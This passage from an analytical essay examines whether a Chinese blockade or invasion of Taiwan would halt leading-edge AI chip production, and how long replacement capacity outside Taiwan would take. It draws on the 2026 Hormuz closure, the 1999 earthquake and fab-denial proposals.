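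Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, a CSIS analysis, judges that the activity of October and November was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise. The two accounts can be reconciled, because operations with separate purposes can still alarm neighbouring countries, and Beijing may welcome that effect. But if Yang is right, the figure of 100 ships is weak evidence that China was practising a blockade. As for the timing, a foreign intelligence source quoted by AsiaOne said China usually holds its drills late in the year because the weather is calmer.

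Over the summer, China flew joint patrols with Russia, sent its coast guard east of Taiwan and tested a missile in the Pacific. Analysts in CNA's *'Extraordinary confluence'* (2026) describe these moves as part of a push to make a wider range of operations routine, though not necessarily as coordinated. Such routines reduce warning, because if a hundred ships put to sea every autumn, Taiwan and the United States will find it harder to recognise the year when China means to keep them there. The 2026 figures give little indication either way of whether China has decided to act, since flights are down on previous years and ships are up.

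### The silicon shield

Taiwan's chip industry is supposed to protect the island in two ways. China would hesitate to attack because its own economy needs Taiwanese chips, and the United States would be more willing to defend Taiwan because American companies need them too.

China's reliance on Taiwan's chips has become a weaker deterrent. American export controls have increasingly cut China off from the leading-edge chips that TSMC makes, so China has less to lose if production stops. Chinese regulators could reduce that reliance further. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they are considering a proposal to prevent companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. China would still lose much of its foreign trade in a war, but that would be true even if Taiwan made no chips.

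The United States probably has a stronger reason to defend Taiwan than it used to, because the AI industry has made it more dependent on the island's chips. The Economist Intelligence Unit considers likely American intervention the biggest deterrent to an invasion. If chips make that intervention more likely, they still deter China. New fabs abroad would gradually undo this effect, as Taiwan's government fears, because the United States would have one less reason to fight if it could make its own accelerators.

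A more basic criticism is that Beijing's claim to Taiwan has never depended on chips. China has claimed the island since 1949, almost four decades before TSMC existed. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing wants unification regardless of any economic benefit, and that a government hoping to seize TSMC would hardly be reducing its own companies' reliance on it. This is a good argument against the idea that China would invade to get the fabs. It also weakens the case that chips protect Taiwan, because a government willing to accept very large losses to take the island is unlikely to be deterred by losing some chips.

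In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) defend a revised version. They accept that trade alone doesn't prevent wars, since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and then found other buyers for its energy. In their view, deterrence depends on whether the attacker could use what it captured. Japan could pump oil from the Indonesian fields it seized in the Second World War, but China could not run TSMC's fabs for long without Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software, which the supplying countries could withhold. If TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, they argue, its fabs would give China a reason to invade.

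Their argument shows that conquest is a poor way to get chips, which removes one motive for war but does much less to deter a government that wants the island for other reasons. Pham and Scholten also discuss the work of Dale Copeland, a political scientist who argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. That theory is worrying for AI chips because American export controls give Beijing good reason to expect that trade won't continue. And if China's aim were to deny chips to the United States, idle fabs would achieve it.

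### An American lead as a motive

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, make the case that AI could give China a reason to attack. It goes roughly like this:

1. The United States has a narrow lead in AI, and that lead depends largely on chips made in Taiwan.
2. Export controls already keep most of those chips from China, so a halt in production would hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones.
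3. Chinese leaders may come to believe that the United States is close to a decisive advantage, perhaps through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a range of tasks.
4. They could then take Taiwan and slow American AI in a single operation.
5. The opportunity shrinks as TSMC builds abroad, so it would be better to act early. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can achieve much independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

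The evidence for the first two steps is solid. The head of Huawei's cloud business said in 2024 that nobody would deny China is short of computing power, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek delayed a model because it didn't have enough. The United States has also openly tried to slow Chinese AI by restricting China's access to chips, so doing the same in return would not be a strange idea to Chinese leaders.

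There is almost no direct evidence for the third step. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick concede that outsiders can't easily tell whether Xi thinks AGI is near. They suggest that Beijing may consider AGI overhyped, since China seems more interested in applying AI in areas such as robotics. They also expect politics to remain the main influence on China's decisions about Taiwan, and list a fragile economy and doubts about the PLA as reasons for Xi to wait.

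China's 2025 export controls on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, are weaker evidence that it is ready to escalate than some people suggest. China loses some sales under the controls and can lift them quickly, but it could lose its navy in a war.

Events since 2025 have weakened the motive somewhat. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and Chinese developers now appear closer to the American frontier than they were in the spring. The Council on Foreign Relations says the American lead is a matter of months, and argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. A country a few months behind and catching up has little reason to risk a war. That could change if a chip shortage left China unable to run its models at the scale American companies can.

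The plan also has a timing problem. A blockade stops new chips from arriving but leaves those already in American data centres running, so it would do the most damage years before a breakthrough, when China's leaders would have the least reason to expect one. By the time a breakthrough looked certain and gave them a motive, much of the computing power would already be installed.

### Conflicts that would happen anyway

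Most of the triggers for a conflict that analysts discuss would exist even without AI chips. Taiwan might re-elect a president whom Beijing detests, or declare independence. Xi might want to settle Taiwan's status before leaving office, and the Communist Party congress in late 2027 may be his last as leader. None of the reasons American officials gave for worrying about 2028 involved chips.

AI rivalry could still worsen a conflict that began over politics. If Beijing responded to an election result with a quarantine, it would have to choose which goods to hold up. Chip exports would be a tempting choice because the United States needs them so badly, and for the same reason Washington might react more forcefully than it would over fruit or machine tools.

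The cause matters for the first premise because it affects which comes first, the conflict or transformative AI. Political conflicts have no particular connection to progress in AI. If their probability is *p* in each year and transformative AI is *n* years away, the chance that the conflict comes first is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Yearly chance of conflict | AI in 2 years | AI in 5 years | AI in 10 years |
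|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the record since 1949) | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% (about the Metaculus rate for invasion) | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 12% (about the Metaculus rate for a blockade) | 23% | 47% | 72% |

The middle row is probably the best guide to the likelihood of a blockade or invasion long enough to threaten chip production. The top row ignores the growth of China's navy, and the bottom row includes closures that might last only a day or two. On that basis, it is reasonable to say that a conflict may well come before transformative AI if that AI is ten years away, but not if it is two years away, especially as an invasion before 2028 looks unlikely.

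The risk of a conflict caused by the AI race would rise as transformative AI approached. Suppose the race added five percentage points to the yearly risk of conflict, but only in the last two years. The chance of a conflict coming first would rise from 10 to 19 per cent if transformative AI were two years away, but only from 40 to 46 per cent if it were ten years away. This added risk therefore matters most to people who expect transformative AI soon, since a short timeline otherwise leaves little time for a war. The five points are illustrative, and the true figure is probably lower, because there is little public evidence that China's leaders see Taiwan as a way to stop American AI.

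## How a conflict would stop chip production in Taiwan

A fab needs uninterrupted electricity, imported gases, chemicals and parts, and thousands of people who know its machines. A blockade would take these away over weeks or months, while a war could take most of them away in a day. The argument's second premise, that a conflict would stop most leading-edge chip production, is therefore much more likely to be true of an invasion than of a milder conflict. Two shocks, an earthquake in 1999 and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, did little lasting damage to Taiwan's chip output.

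### Seven ways to stop a fab

| What goes wrong | How soon production suffers | Time to recover once the cause has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Power fails | At once in a blackout; in about two months if no fuel arrives and chipmakers have priority | Weeks to months |
| Helium and imported chemicals run out | Several weeks to a few months | Weeks |
| Spare parts and foreign maintenance stop | Gradually, over weeks and months | Weeks to months |
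| Finished chips cannot leave | Customers run short within weeks, but the fabs can carry on | Days, because stored chips still work |
| Fighting damages the plants | At once | Years, if it destroys clean rooms or lithography machines |
| Someone disables the machines on purpose | At once | Days to years, depending on the method |
| Engineers flee, refuse to work or join their army units | Days | Depends on how many come back |

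The times for chemicals and parts are rough estimates, because TSMC does not publish the size of its stocks.

Of the seven, a loss of power would do harm the soonest and has the best evidence. In the CSIS blockade games, rationing electricity kept the fabs running for weeks, but rationing doesn't help once the grid itself is down. Back-up generators protect workers and the most delicate equipment, but they can't run a fab at full production. TSMC alone uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity.

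A siege would disrupt the supply of some materials more than others. Plants beside the fabs extract nitrogen from the air, so its supply depends only on electricity. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern of a circuit, comes mostly from Japan and keeps for only months, so TSMC couldn't stockpile enough for a long siege. Spare parts would run out at different times. A large fab has many machines of each type, and technicians could strip one to repair another, so output would probably fall for a while before it stopped.

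Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that the company relies on a real-time connection with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States, and that an attack would make its factories "non-operable". *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions* (Hunter, 2023) reports his comments and a similar view from Chris Miller, author of the industry history *Chip War*. Unlike Miller, Liu had an obvious interest in telling Beijing that his company wasn't worth seizing.

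A closure that affected only exports would do the least damage, since chips don't spoil and a few flights can carry a great many. A rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so a freighter with a 100-tonne load could carry roughly 5,000 accelerators. But closed airports would also keep out South Korean memory, and packaging lines could then run short of it while nearby fabs were still making processors.

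### Why a short stop becomes a long one

A leading-edge wafer spends about three months in the fab and goes through more than a thousand steps. If the power fails, wafers inside a machine are usually ruined, because the machine can't resume a half-finished layer. Wafers waiting between steps are also at risk, because some surfaces react with air and moisture and have to go through the next step within hours. Without power, the clean-room fans stop and dust settles, vacuum chambers leak, and equipment that needs a precise temperature drifts from it.

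After a power outage, engineers must requalify a fab's machines before production can resume. They clean the rooms, restore the vacuum in the chambers, recalibrate each machine and run test wafers through it. They process customers' wafers only once the measurements are back within limits. Requalification takes days for some machines and weeks for a whole fab, because every wafer passes through lithography dozens of times and a delay there holds up the entire line.

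The number of wafers at risk is the number started each month multiplied by the number of months each takes to finish. TSMC was starting nearly 150,000 wafers a month on its 3-nanometre process in the first half of 2026 and another 50,000 to 60,000 at 2 nanometres, according to TrendForce (2026), which cites Taiwanese press reports. At three months each, about 600,000 wafers were in progress on those two processes. At $18,500 each, Epoch AI's estimate for a Blackwell wafer, they would be worth about $11 billion when finished, though wafers from these newer processes cost more than Blackwell wafers.

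A fab can take weeks to recover from a power cut that lasts days. A winter storm in February 2021 forced Samsung to shut its fab in Austin, Texas. The power cut lasted days, but the fab did not return to near-normal production until about the end of March, and the stoppage affected some 71,000 wafers. The fab was making older chips, which have fewer manufacturing steps that can go wrong than leading-edge chips do.

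The output lost in a blockade equals the time the fabs stand idle, plus the time to requalify them, plus up to three months to refill their lines with new wafers. Suppose the fabs stop in week 9 and power comes back in week 20. They would lose 11 weeks to idleness, perhaps 4 to requalification and up to 13 to refilling, or up to about 28 weeks in total. With warning, TSMC could stop starting new wafers and bring those in process to a safe point, which would save some of the 13 weeks. So a five-month blockade that left the fabs intact might eliminate about half a year of chip output, a serious loss but much smaller than the loss of several years that the rest of the argument depends on.

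### The 1999 earthquake

On 21 September 1999, an earthquake of magnitude 7.6 struck central Taiwan and killed about 2,400 people. It damaged a substation and transmission lines that carried electricity to the north, including to the fabs in Hsinchu, about 110 kilometres from the epicentre. The fab buildings survived, but the shaking broke quartz furnace tubes and knocked machines out of alignment. The lack of power was a bigger problem, and the government gave the chipmakers high priority for reconnection.

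The fabs lost roughly one to two weeks of output, or about 2 to 4 per cent of a year's total, and most were close to full production within a month. TSMC's revenue for 1999 still rose by more than 40 per cent.

In April 2024 another earthquake of magnitude 7 or more hit Taiwan, off the east coast. The power grid largely kept working, and TSMC had over 70 per cent of its equipment running again within ten hours. The comparison is imperfect because TSMC had strengthened its fabs between the two earthquakes and the shaking was different, but it suggests that losing electricity delays production more than strong shaking does.

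The 1999 earthquake is a good guide to how fast engineers can restart an undamaged fab with outside help. Ports and airports stayed open, suppliers flew in replacement parts, and crews could repair power lines without coming under fire. A war would remove these advantages, so a month is close to the shortest recovery one could expect after a general blackout.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

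The United States and Israel attacked Iran around the start of March 2026. Iran struck Ras Laffan, the complex from which Qatar exports its natural gas, and threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. Taiwan was badly exposed because it relied on Qatar for natural gas and helium. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, calculates that in 2025 Qatar supplied 34 per cent of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas, enough for about 16 per cent of its electricity, and 86 per cent of its helium. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports, nearly all of them helium, at almost 88 per cent, up from 46 per cent four years earlier.

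Helium is a by-product of some gas fields. Chipmakers use it for cooling and finding leaks, and they have no large-scale substitute.

The strikes removed about 17 per cent of Qatar's gas export capacity, and the danger in the strait held up most of the rest. Repairs were expected to take three to five years. If nothing had replaced the Qatari gas, Taiwan's 12-day reserve would have covered the missing third for about five weeks. The closure lasted far longer. Asian Oil and Gas' *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) reports that ship trackers saw no Qatari gas tankers pass through the strait in August and only a few in September. At the end of September, The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026) reported that shipments to Asian and European buyers would stay suspended into November and early December.

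Gas from other suppliers kept Taiwan's power on. CPC, the state company that imports all of Taiwan's gas, bought cargoes from the United States and Australia, including some originally bound for Japan and South Korea. Both countries reportedly cooperated, and Simorre points out that they need Taiwan's chips. By early April the government had secured enough gas for April and May, and it asked a large coal plant at Mailiao to generate more power. It also applied to renew the licence of the nuclear plant that had closed in 2025, though a restart would take at least months.

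CPC expected all this to add $6.5 billion to its spending on oil and gas by June or July, and power stations paid 41.6 per cent more for gas from April. The state absorbed most of the cost, so it barely affected chipmakers.

Taiwan's gas stock, which ships kept refilling, was roughly at its normal level when Gotrade's *TSMC Posts Record Q1 but Chip Supply Chain Faces War Risk* (2026) warned that the island had "only 11 days" of gas left.

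Helium prices roughly doubled when the market lost Qatar's supply, but TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on chip sales or production anywhere after ten weeks. Helium had looked like the bigger threat to the fabs because Taiwan had almost no other supplier. Petroni and Orru explain in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that chip companies use only about a quarter of the world's helium, so the roughly 70 per cent produced outside Qatar was nearly three times what they needed. Chip companies could also outbid almost any other buyer, because helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip. Underground caverns in Texas, Germany and Russia held more than a year's supply for the industry.

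TSMC had also prepared. It expanded its helium recycling after an earlier shortage and can now recover up to 80 or 90 per cent of the helium it uses in some processes. Its finance chief told investors in April that the company had several suppliers and a safety stock, according to *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (ARY News, 2026). *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) used customs data to show that the United States had become Taiwan's main source of helium and other rare gases by July. The country had supplied just over 4 per cent of Taiwan's helium imports in 2025.

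TSMC's output didn't fall. TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) gives sales of NT$3.39 trillion for January to August, up 39 per cent on the year before, with the highest monthly figure in August. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, up 41 per cent, and a company forecast of at least $52.3 billion for the fourth quarter. Higher prices can raise revenue, and TSMC did charge more for its best chips, but TrendForce's report of growing wafer starts also suggests that output didn't fall. *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports a lower profit margin, but attributes it to the new 2-nanometre process and not to helium or energy.

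Companies with thinner margins fared worse. Liu Pei-Chen, a Taiwanese economist whom Simorre interviewed, said that smaller chipmakers faced longer waits and that helium costs were reducing their profits. In October, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) still described the helium supply chain as in crisis. Leading-edge chips were the last product anyone would allow to run short, which helps AI supply in any shortage where scarce goods go to the highest bidders.

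### Why a blockade of Taiwan would be different

The Hormuz closure cut off gas and helium from Qatar, and Taiwan turned to other suppliers. A blockade of Taiwan would make gas from Australia and helium from Texas just as hard to land as supplies from Qatar. Taiwan's ability to outbid other buyers would matter much less, because it would struggle to find ships whose owners and crews were willing to sail, or a navy to escort them. The helium storage caverns that reassured markets in 2026 are all on other continents, and Taiwan can't keep a large reserve in shipping containers because liquid helium boils away in them within weeks.

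A blockade would also cause several shortages at once. In 2026 the fabs had to adapt to expensive energy and scarce helium, but everything else arrived on time. Under a blockade they would run short of gas, coal, photoresist, spare parts and Korean memory within the same few weeks, and running out of any one of them could stop production. Recycling and safety stocks would keep the fabs running for longer, though TSMC hasn't said how much longer.

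China also has more direct ways to restrict supply. In July 2026 it temporarily banned helium exports, having supplied about 5 per cent of Taiwan's helium the year before. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, interprets the ban as protection for Chinese users rather than a move against Taiwan.

The Hormuz closure is more worrying as evidence of how long a sea route can stay closed. In *The Strait of Hormuz crisis threatened Asia's oil and gas lifeline*, Silver (2026) quotes energy analysts who were struck by how easily and cheaply Iran closed the strait. Before the war, many observers had thought Iran lacked the means. China's forces are far stronger than Iran's, but Hormuz is only about 20 miles wide, whereas Taiwan has ports on more than one coast. The episode makes a closure of many months easier to believe, though it doesn't show that China could seal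 off Taiwan. It would take a closure of that length to exhaust the fabs' stocks.

Whether the second premise holds for a blockade depends mainly on how long the blockade lasts. Most leading-edge production would very likely have stopped after three or four months with almost nothing getting through.

### The "Broken Nest" proposal

Taiwan could also stop the fabs itself. McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed in *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, that Taiwan should threaten to do so.

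They start from the claim that the United States can no longer count on defeating an invasion. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to take Taiwan in 14 hours, while it expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. (In the CSIS games, by contrast, Taiwan's army was still holding out after weeks.) If the United States can't promise to stop an invasion, they reason, it should help to make the result not worth having. In their plan:

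- Taiwan and the United States would prepare to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, possibly with an automatic mechanism so that Beijing could not hope for a change of heart.
- The United States and its allies would announce plans to evacuate skilled chip workers and give them refuge.
- Taiwan would publicise plans to hit chip factories on the mainland with missiles, and the allies would prepare an embargo on chip exports to China.
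- The United States would restate that it does not support Taiwanese independence, so that waiting seemed less costly to China.

McKinney and Harris cite a precedent from the Second World War, when Sweden threatened to wreck its own iron ore mines, which German industry needed, to help deter a Nazi invasion. They concede that Taiwanese people would dislike the idea, but think it would hurt them far less than a war between great powers.

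The article became the journal's most downloaded over two years, and it drew plenty of opposition. Eric Chan wrote in soon after publication to disagree, according to the US Army War College. A paper in the next issue, quoted by Hunter, objected to telling partners that America would "help them blow up the one industry that makes them economically relevant". Besides being insulting, a plan to destroy the chips on the first day is a practical problem, because American voters would know that one of their reasons to defend Taiwan would soon be gone.

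The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that Taiwan would need TSMC's chips for its own missiles, and that an embargo would deny the chips to China without destroying anything. The missile argument is rather weak, because most weapons use older chips and Taiwan would fight a short war with the missiles it already had. The embargo is a better alternative because it can be lifted afterwards.

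A more serious weakness is that China might not believe Taiwan's government would destroy the country's most valuable industry while its army was still fighting. An automatic trigger would address that doubt, but a false alarm could set it off. Someone would have to define when an invasion is "confirmed", and the hundred ships that China puts to sea every autumn could be mistaken for an invasion fleet.

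The proposal to destroy the fabs is also weaker now than it was in 2021, when McKinney and Harris could call TSMC China's most important chip supplier. Export controls now keep most leading-edge chips from China, so destroying the fabs would mainly harm American AI companies. Beijing would want that outcome if it ever attacked to slow American AI.

### Disabling machines and evacuating people

Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, compare demolishing the fabs with two less drastic ways of denying them to China. They expect the threat of demolition to have little influence on Beijing, and they worry that carrying it out would damage Taiwanese morale and let China claim that "separatists" had ruined the island's economy.

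They find it more plausible that Taiwan would sabotage selected equipment as a last resort. Chen Ming-tong, who headed Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said that even if China got hold of the golden hen, "it won't be able to lay golden eggs". Foreign suppliers might be able to disable equipment remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could do this to its machines in Taiwan. If Taiwan survived the invasion, it might be able to reverse the disabling, unlike damage from explosives, which makes it easier to believe that a government would give the order.

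Evacuation would take away the people who know how to run the fabs. Much of that knowledge isn't written down, so losing a few hundred of the right engineers could do as much harm as losing machines. Yadav and Reason think a "boatlift" of these engineers is unlikely, because the organisers would have to identify the irreplaceable staff and then persuade them both to go and to come back later. Leaving before the fighting starts would make the government seem to have given up, and would harm the fabs even if no attack came. Once a blockade has begun, the engineers may be unable to leave. Many would refuse to leave their families, and some would have to report as army reservists.

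Under plans to deny the fabs to China, an invasion would end production even if China won quickly and took care not to damage the buildings.

### Could China run captured fabs?

Some American officials have feared that China would instead take the fabs and keep them running. In 2022 a prominent Chinese economist said that China "must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argues that this would fail mainly because foreign suppliers would cut China off, a reason Pham and Scholten also give. It adds that the fighting might damage the plants and that many engineers would be gone or unwilling to work. China could capture the ASML machines already in Taiwan, but it would still need ASML's parts and software to keep them working.

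This argument is convincing for the first few years at the leading edge. A captured fab with willing staff might run on existing stocks for weeks or months, with output falling as machines failed. Older production lines could last longer, since Chinese companies make more of the equipment for them, and their chips would have some value for AI. Yadav and Reason suggest that training a model on older chips might cost up to 10 or 20 times as much, which would be painful but possible for a government. China is also developing its own extreme-ultraviolet machines, and studying TSMC's would help.

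The case is weakest in assuming that the embargo would last. Yadav and Reason doubt that it would, because sanctions on that scale would badly damage the economies of the countries imposing them. Dutch and Japanese suppliers would lose their biggest customer. Chip buyers everywhere would be desperate, and Beijing could offer to resume sales as soon as the parts arrived.

Washington and its allies would be most tempted to supply fabs under Beijing's control if Taiwan gave in to a blockade without much fighting, leaving the fabs undamaged and most of the engineers at home. No physical obstacle would then prevent production from restarting within months. If the allies refused to supply the fabs, they would have to go without most of the world's AI chips until they had built replacements. They would probably refuse at first, given how hard they have worked to keep such chips from China, but how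 long the stoppage lasted would then depend on a political decision that they could reverse at any time.

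## How long it would take to replace the lost production

If a war wrecked Taiwan's fabs, or an embargo kept them idle, the rest of the world would have to make AI accelerators in its existing factories while it built more. The argument's third premise, that replacement would take years, is almost certainly true of Taiwan's full output, because even a single fab takes years to build. But AI companies wouldn't need the full output. They could get some wafers sooner by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, though advanced packaging would be much harder to find.

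### Leading-edge fabs outside Taiwan

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, would be the most useful surviving site, because it already makes Blackwell dies. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), as of 5 December 2026 one fab had run a 4-nanometre process in volume since late 2024, a second was expected to start volume production at 3 nanometres in the second half of 2027, and a third at 2 nanometres by the end of the decade. The fifth, where construction began on 4 December, had no public production date.

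TSMC doesn't publish the output of the 4-nanometre fab. In 2020 the company planned for 20,000 wafers a month, according to the encyclopedia entry *TSMC Arizona*. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, a page from a data aggregator, puts output at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, with a yield of 92 per cent. Yield, the share of dies that work, means little without the die size, since a large die is more likely to contain a defect. TSMC's only statement on yield, that it is comparable to that of its fabs in Taiwan, is more useful.

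TSMC's Phoenix fab alone could make the dies for six million Blackwell accelerators a year if Apple and the fab's other customers gave up their capacity there. This assumes 20,000 wafers a month, 50 good dies per wafer and two dies per accelerator.

| Company and place | Leading-edge process at the end of 2026 | Wafers a month | Yield | Plans to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm | 10,000–30,000 | Comparable to Taiwan | 3 nm in late 2027, then 2 nm |
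| TSMC, Japan | None | None | – | A second fab, possibly at 4 nm |
| Samsung, South Korea | 5 nm to 2 nm | Not published | Needs work at 2 nm | A 2 nm fab in Taylor, Texas |
| Intel, United States and Ireland | 2 nm class and slightly older | Not published | Not published | A fab in Ohio in 2030 or 2031 |
| Rapidus, Japan | 2 nm prototypes | Very few | Not published | Volume production from 2027 |
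| SMIC, China | 7 nm, some 5 nm class | Not published | Probably low | More of the same, without extreme-ultraviolet machines |

TSMC, Samsung and Intel have all started 2-nanometre-class production, but Borecraft's *The three foundries (Intel, Samsung, TSMC) aren't running the same race anymore* describes Samsung as still concentrating on its yields. Rapidus, a young company backed by the Japanese government, has never sold a chip in volume. TSMC had planned to make 6- and 7-nanometre chips at its second Japanese fab. By late 2025 it was considering 4-nanometre chips instead, which could delay the fab, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025).

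Some counts suggest that much more capacity would survive. The Federal Reserve (2025) found that Taiwan had only 52 per cent of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below in 2023, with 18 per cent in South Korea, 15 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent elsewhere. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan at 62 per cent of the most advanced logic. The American share in 2023 must have been almost all Intel's, because TSMC had not yet opened in Phoenix. Intel uses its fabs mainly for its own processors. On the broadest count, perhaps half of the world's leading-edge production lines are outside Taiwan, but few of them have made an accelerator for another company. Epoch AI's estimate that TSMC has 85 to 95 per cent is a better guide to what Nvidia could use straight away.

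China's fabs would probably keep running, but they wouldn't supply American companies. SMIC, the country's leading foundry, can't buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing each layer several times with older machines, which costs more and ruins more chips. In 2023, Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* put the gap at five years and two process generations, compared with the council's estimate of ten years. China's share of the world's accelerators would rise sharply after a cut-off simply because other countries would be making fewer.

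Current plans would move a good deal of production out of Taiwan by the early 2030s. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists 12 TSMC facilities in the United States at a total cost of $265 billion. An earlier, smaller version of the plan was expected to put about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below in Arizona once built, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. Trump expects the United States to have half of all chip manufacturing by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the expansion can come fast enough to matter for the AI race, citing shortages of labour and water. TSMC is also still expanding in Taiwan, where a new fab in the south should start production in the first half of 2028, according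 to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026).

### Why chips from Phoenix still need Taiwan

Wafers made at TSMC's Phoenix fabs still have to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing, as Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out. TSMC only began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reports that two packaging plants should open there by 2028. If Taiwan were cut off before then, the Phoenix fabs could keep making chips, but TSMC would have no line to package them.

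Other companies could package some of them. Intel has plants in New Mexico and Malaysia that join dies with small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. Samsung has its own packaging technology in South Korea. Amkor, an American packaging company, does related work in South Korea and is building a large plant in Arizona, which it hopes to open in 2028. None of these operations comes close to the 70,000 wafers a month that TSMC's CoWoS lines could process at the end of 2025. An interposer wafer holds about 15 Blackwells, so packaging six million a year would take more than 30,000 wafers a month.

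Packaging lines are easier to add than fabs because they don't need extreme-ultraviolet machines and have far fewer steps. TSMC increased its CoWoS packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years. But it relied on its own engineers and nearby suppliers, and a rival starting after a cut-off would have neither.

### The steps, and how far they overlap

| Step | Likely time | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
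| Redesign a chip for another foundry | 1 to 2 years | At once |
| Build the shell and clean room | 1.5 to 3 years | At once, given a site with power and water |
| Get lithography machines from ASML | 1 to 1.5 years for a new order, longer for a full set | At once |
| Install the machines and qualify the line | About 1 year | When the clean room is ready |
| Raise yields to a good level | 6 months to 2 years | When the first wafers come out |
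| Build a packaging line | 1 to 2 years | At once |

A new fab on bare ground would take about three to six years to reach good output, and one whose shell is already standing could take perhaps two. These times are rough, and a government in a hurry could shorten some of them.

TSMC's fabs in Phoenix are the best evidence of how long the whole process takes outside Taiwan. Construction of the 4-nanometre fab began in April 2021, according to Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab*, and volume production began about three and a half years later. The 3-nanometre fab is taking longer. TSMC (2022) announced in December 2022 that construction had started and production would begin in 2026. The company later delayed production to 2028, then American customers persuaded it to bring the date forward to the second half of 2027, as Focus Taiwan reported. If TSMC meets that date, the fab will have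 taken almost five years.

Some of the delay was avoidable. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC finished the building in 2025 but planned to start moving equipment in only in the fourth quarter of 2026. In an emergency, TSMC wouldn't wait a year to equip a finished building. The company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that a new fab takes two to three years, which is probably about as fast as an experienced builder can go in peacetime.

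After installation, engineers need up to a year to qualify the line and increase output, and sometimes longer for the newest processes, according to the TrendForce report. They have to make every step work in a new building with new machines. A wafer takes about three months to go through all the steps, so a team can complete only about four attempts a year if it waits for each to finish before starting the next. It can overlap attempts, but then it has to start each one before it can learn from the finished wafers of the previous one.

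#### Lithography machines

ASML would be the bottleneck for a full replacement. Yadav and Reason say that TSMC owns half of all ASML's machines, which is probably true only of the extreme-ultraviolet ones. A rough calculation gives the scale:

- TSMC starts about 200,000 wafers a month on its 3- and 2-nanometre processes.
- If each wafer needs 20 exposures in an extreme-ultraviolet machine, that makes 4 million exposures a month.
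- A machine that handles 1,500 wafers a day manages 45,000 exposures a month.
- Replacing those two processes would therefore take about 90 machines.

ASML sold 44 of these machines in 2024. It has since raised its output, but 90 machines would still take most of two years' production, and other customers also want them. Machines that TSMC had ordered for Taiwan, such as those for the new Tainan fab, could go to Arizona, Texas or South Korea instead. This is the main reason to expect some new capacity within two years of a cut-off.

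The speed of replacement would depend more on machines and people than on money. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, once estimated that $23 billion of subsidies should secure enough leading-edge capacity to meet American demand until about 2027. TSMC alone planned to invest more than twice that in 2026, and its chips were still in short supply.

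#### Moving a design

Samsung or Intel can't simply take over production of a chip designed for TSMC. CSET makes the general point that one manufacturer's logic chips are not direct substitutes for another's, and Stratechery says that adapting a chip to a new process takes years. The designers have to redraw the circuits to fit the new foundry's rules, order new masks, wait for the first wafers, and fix any faults. Samsung would also have to break promises to existing customers to make room.

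Nvidia has switched manufacturers before. Samsung made most of its 2020 generation of gaming chips, though not that year's data-centre accelerator. After a cut-off, Nvidia's quickest option would be to keep making Blackwell chips in Phoenix, where the design already works, and postpone newer designs. It would forgo a generation or two of improvement but avoid a year or more of redesign.

### Estimates from 20 months to 15 years

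| Estimate | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
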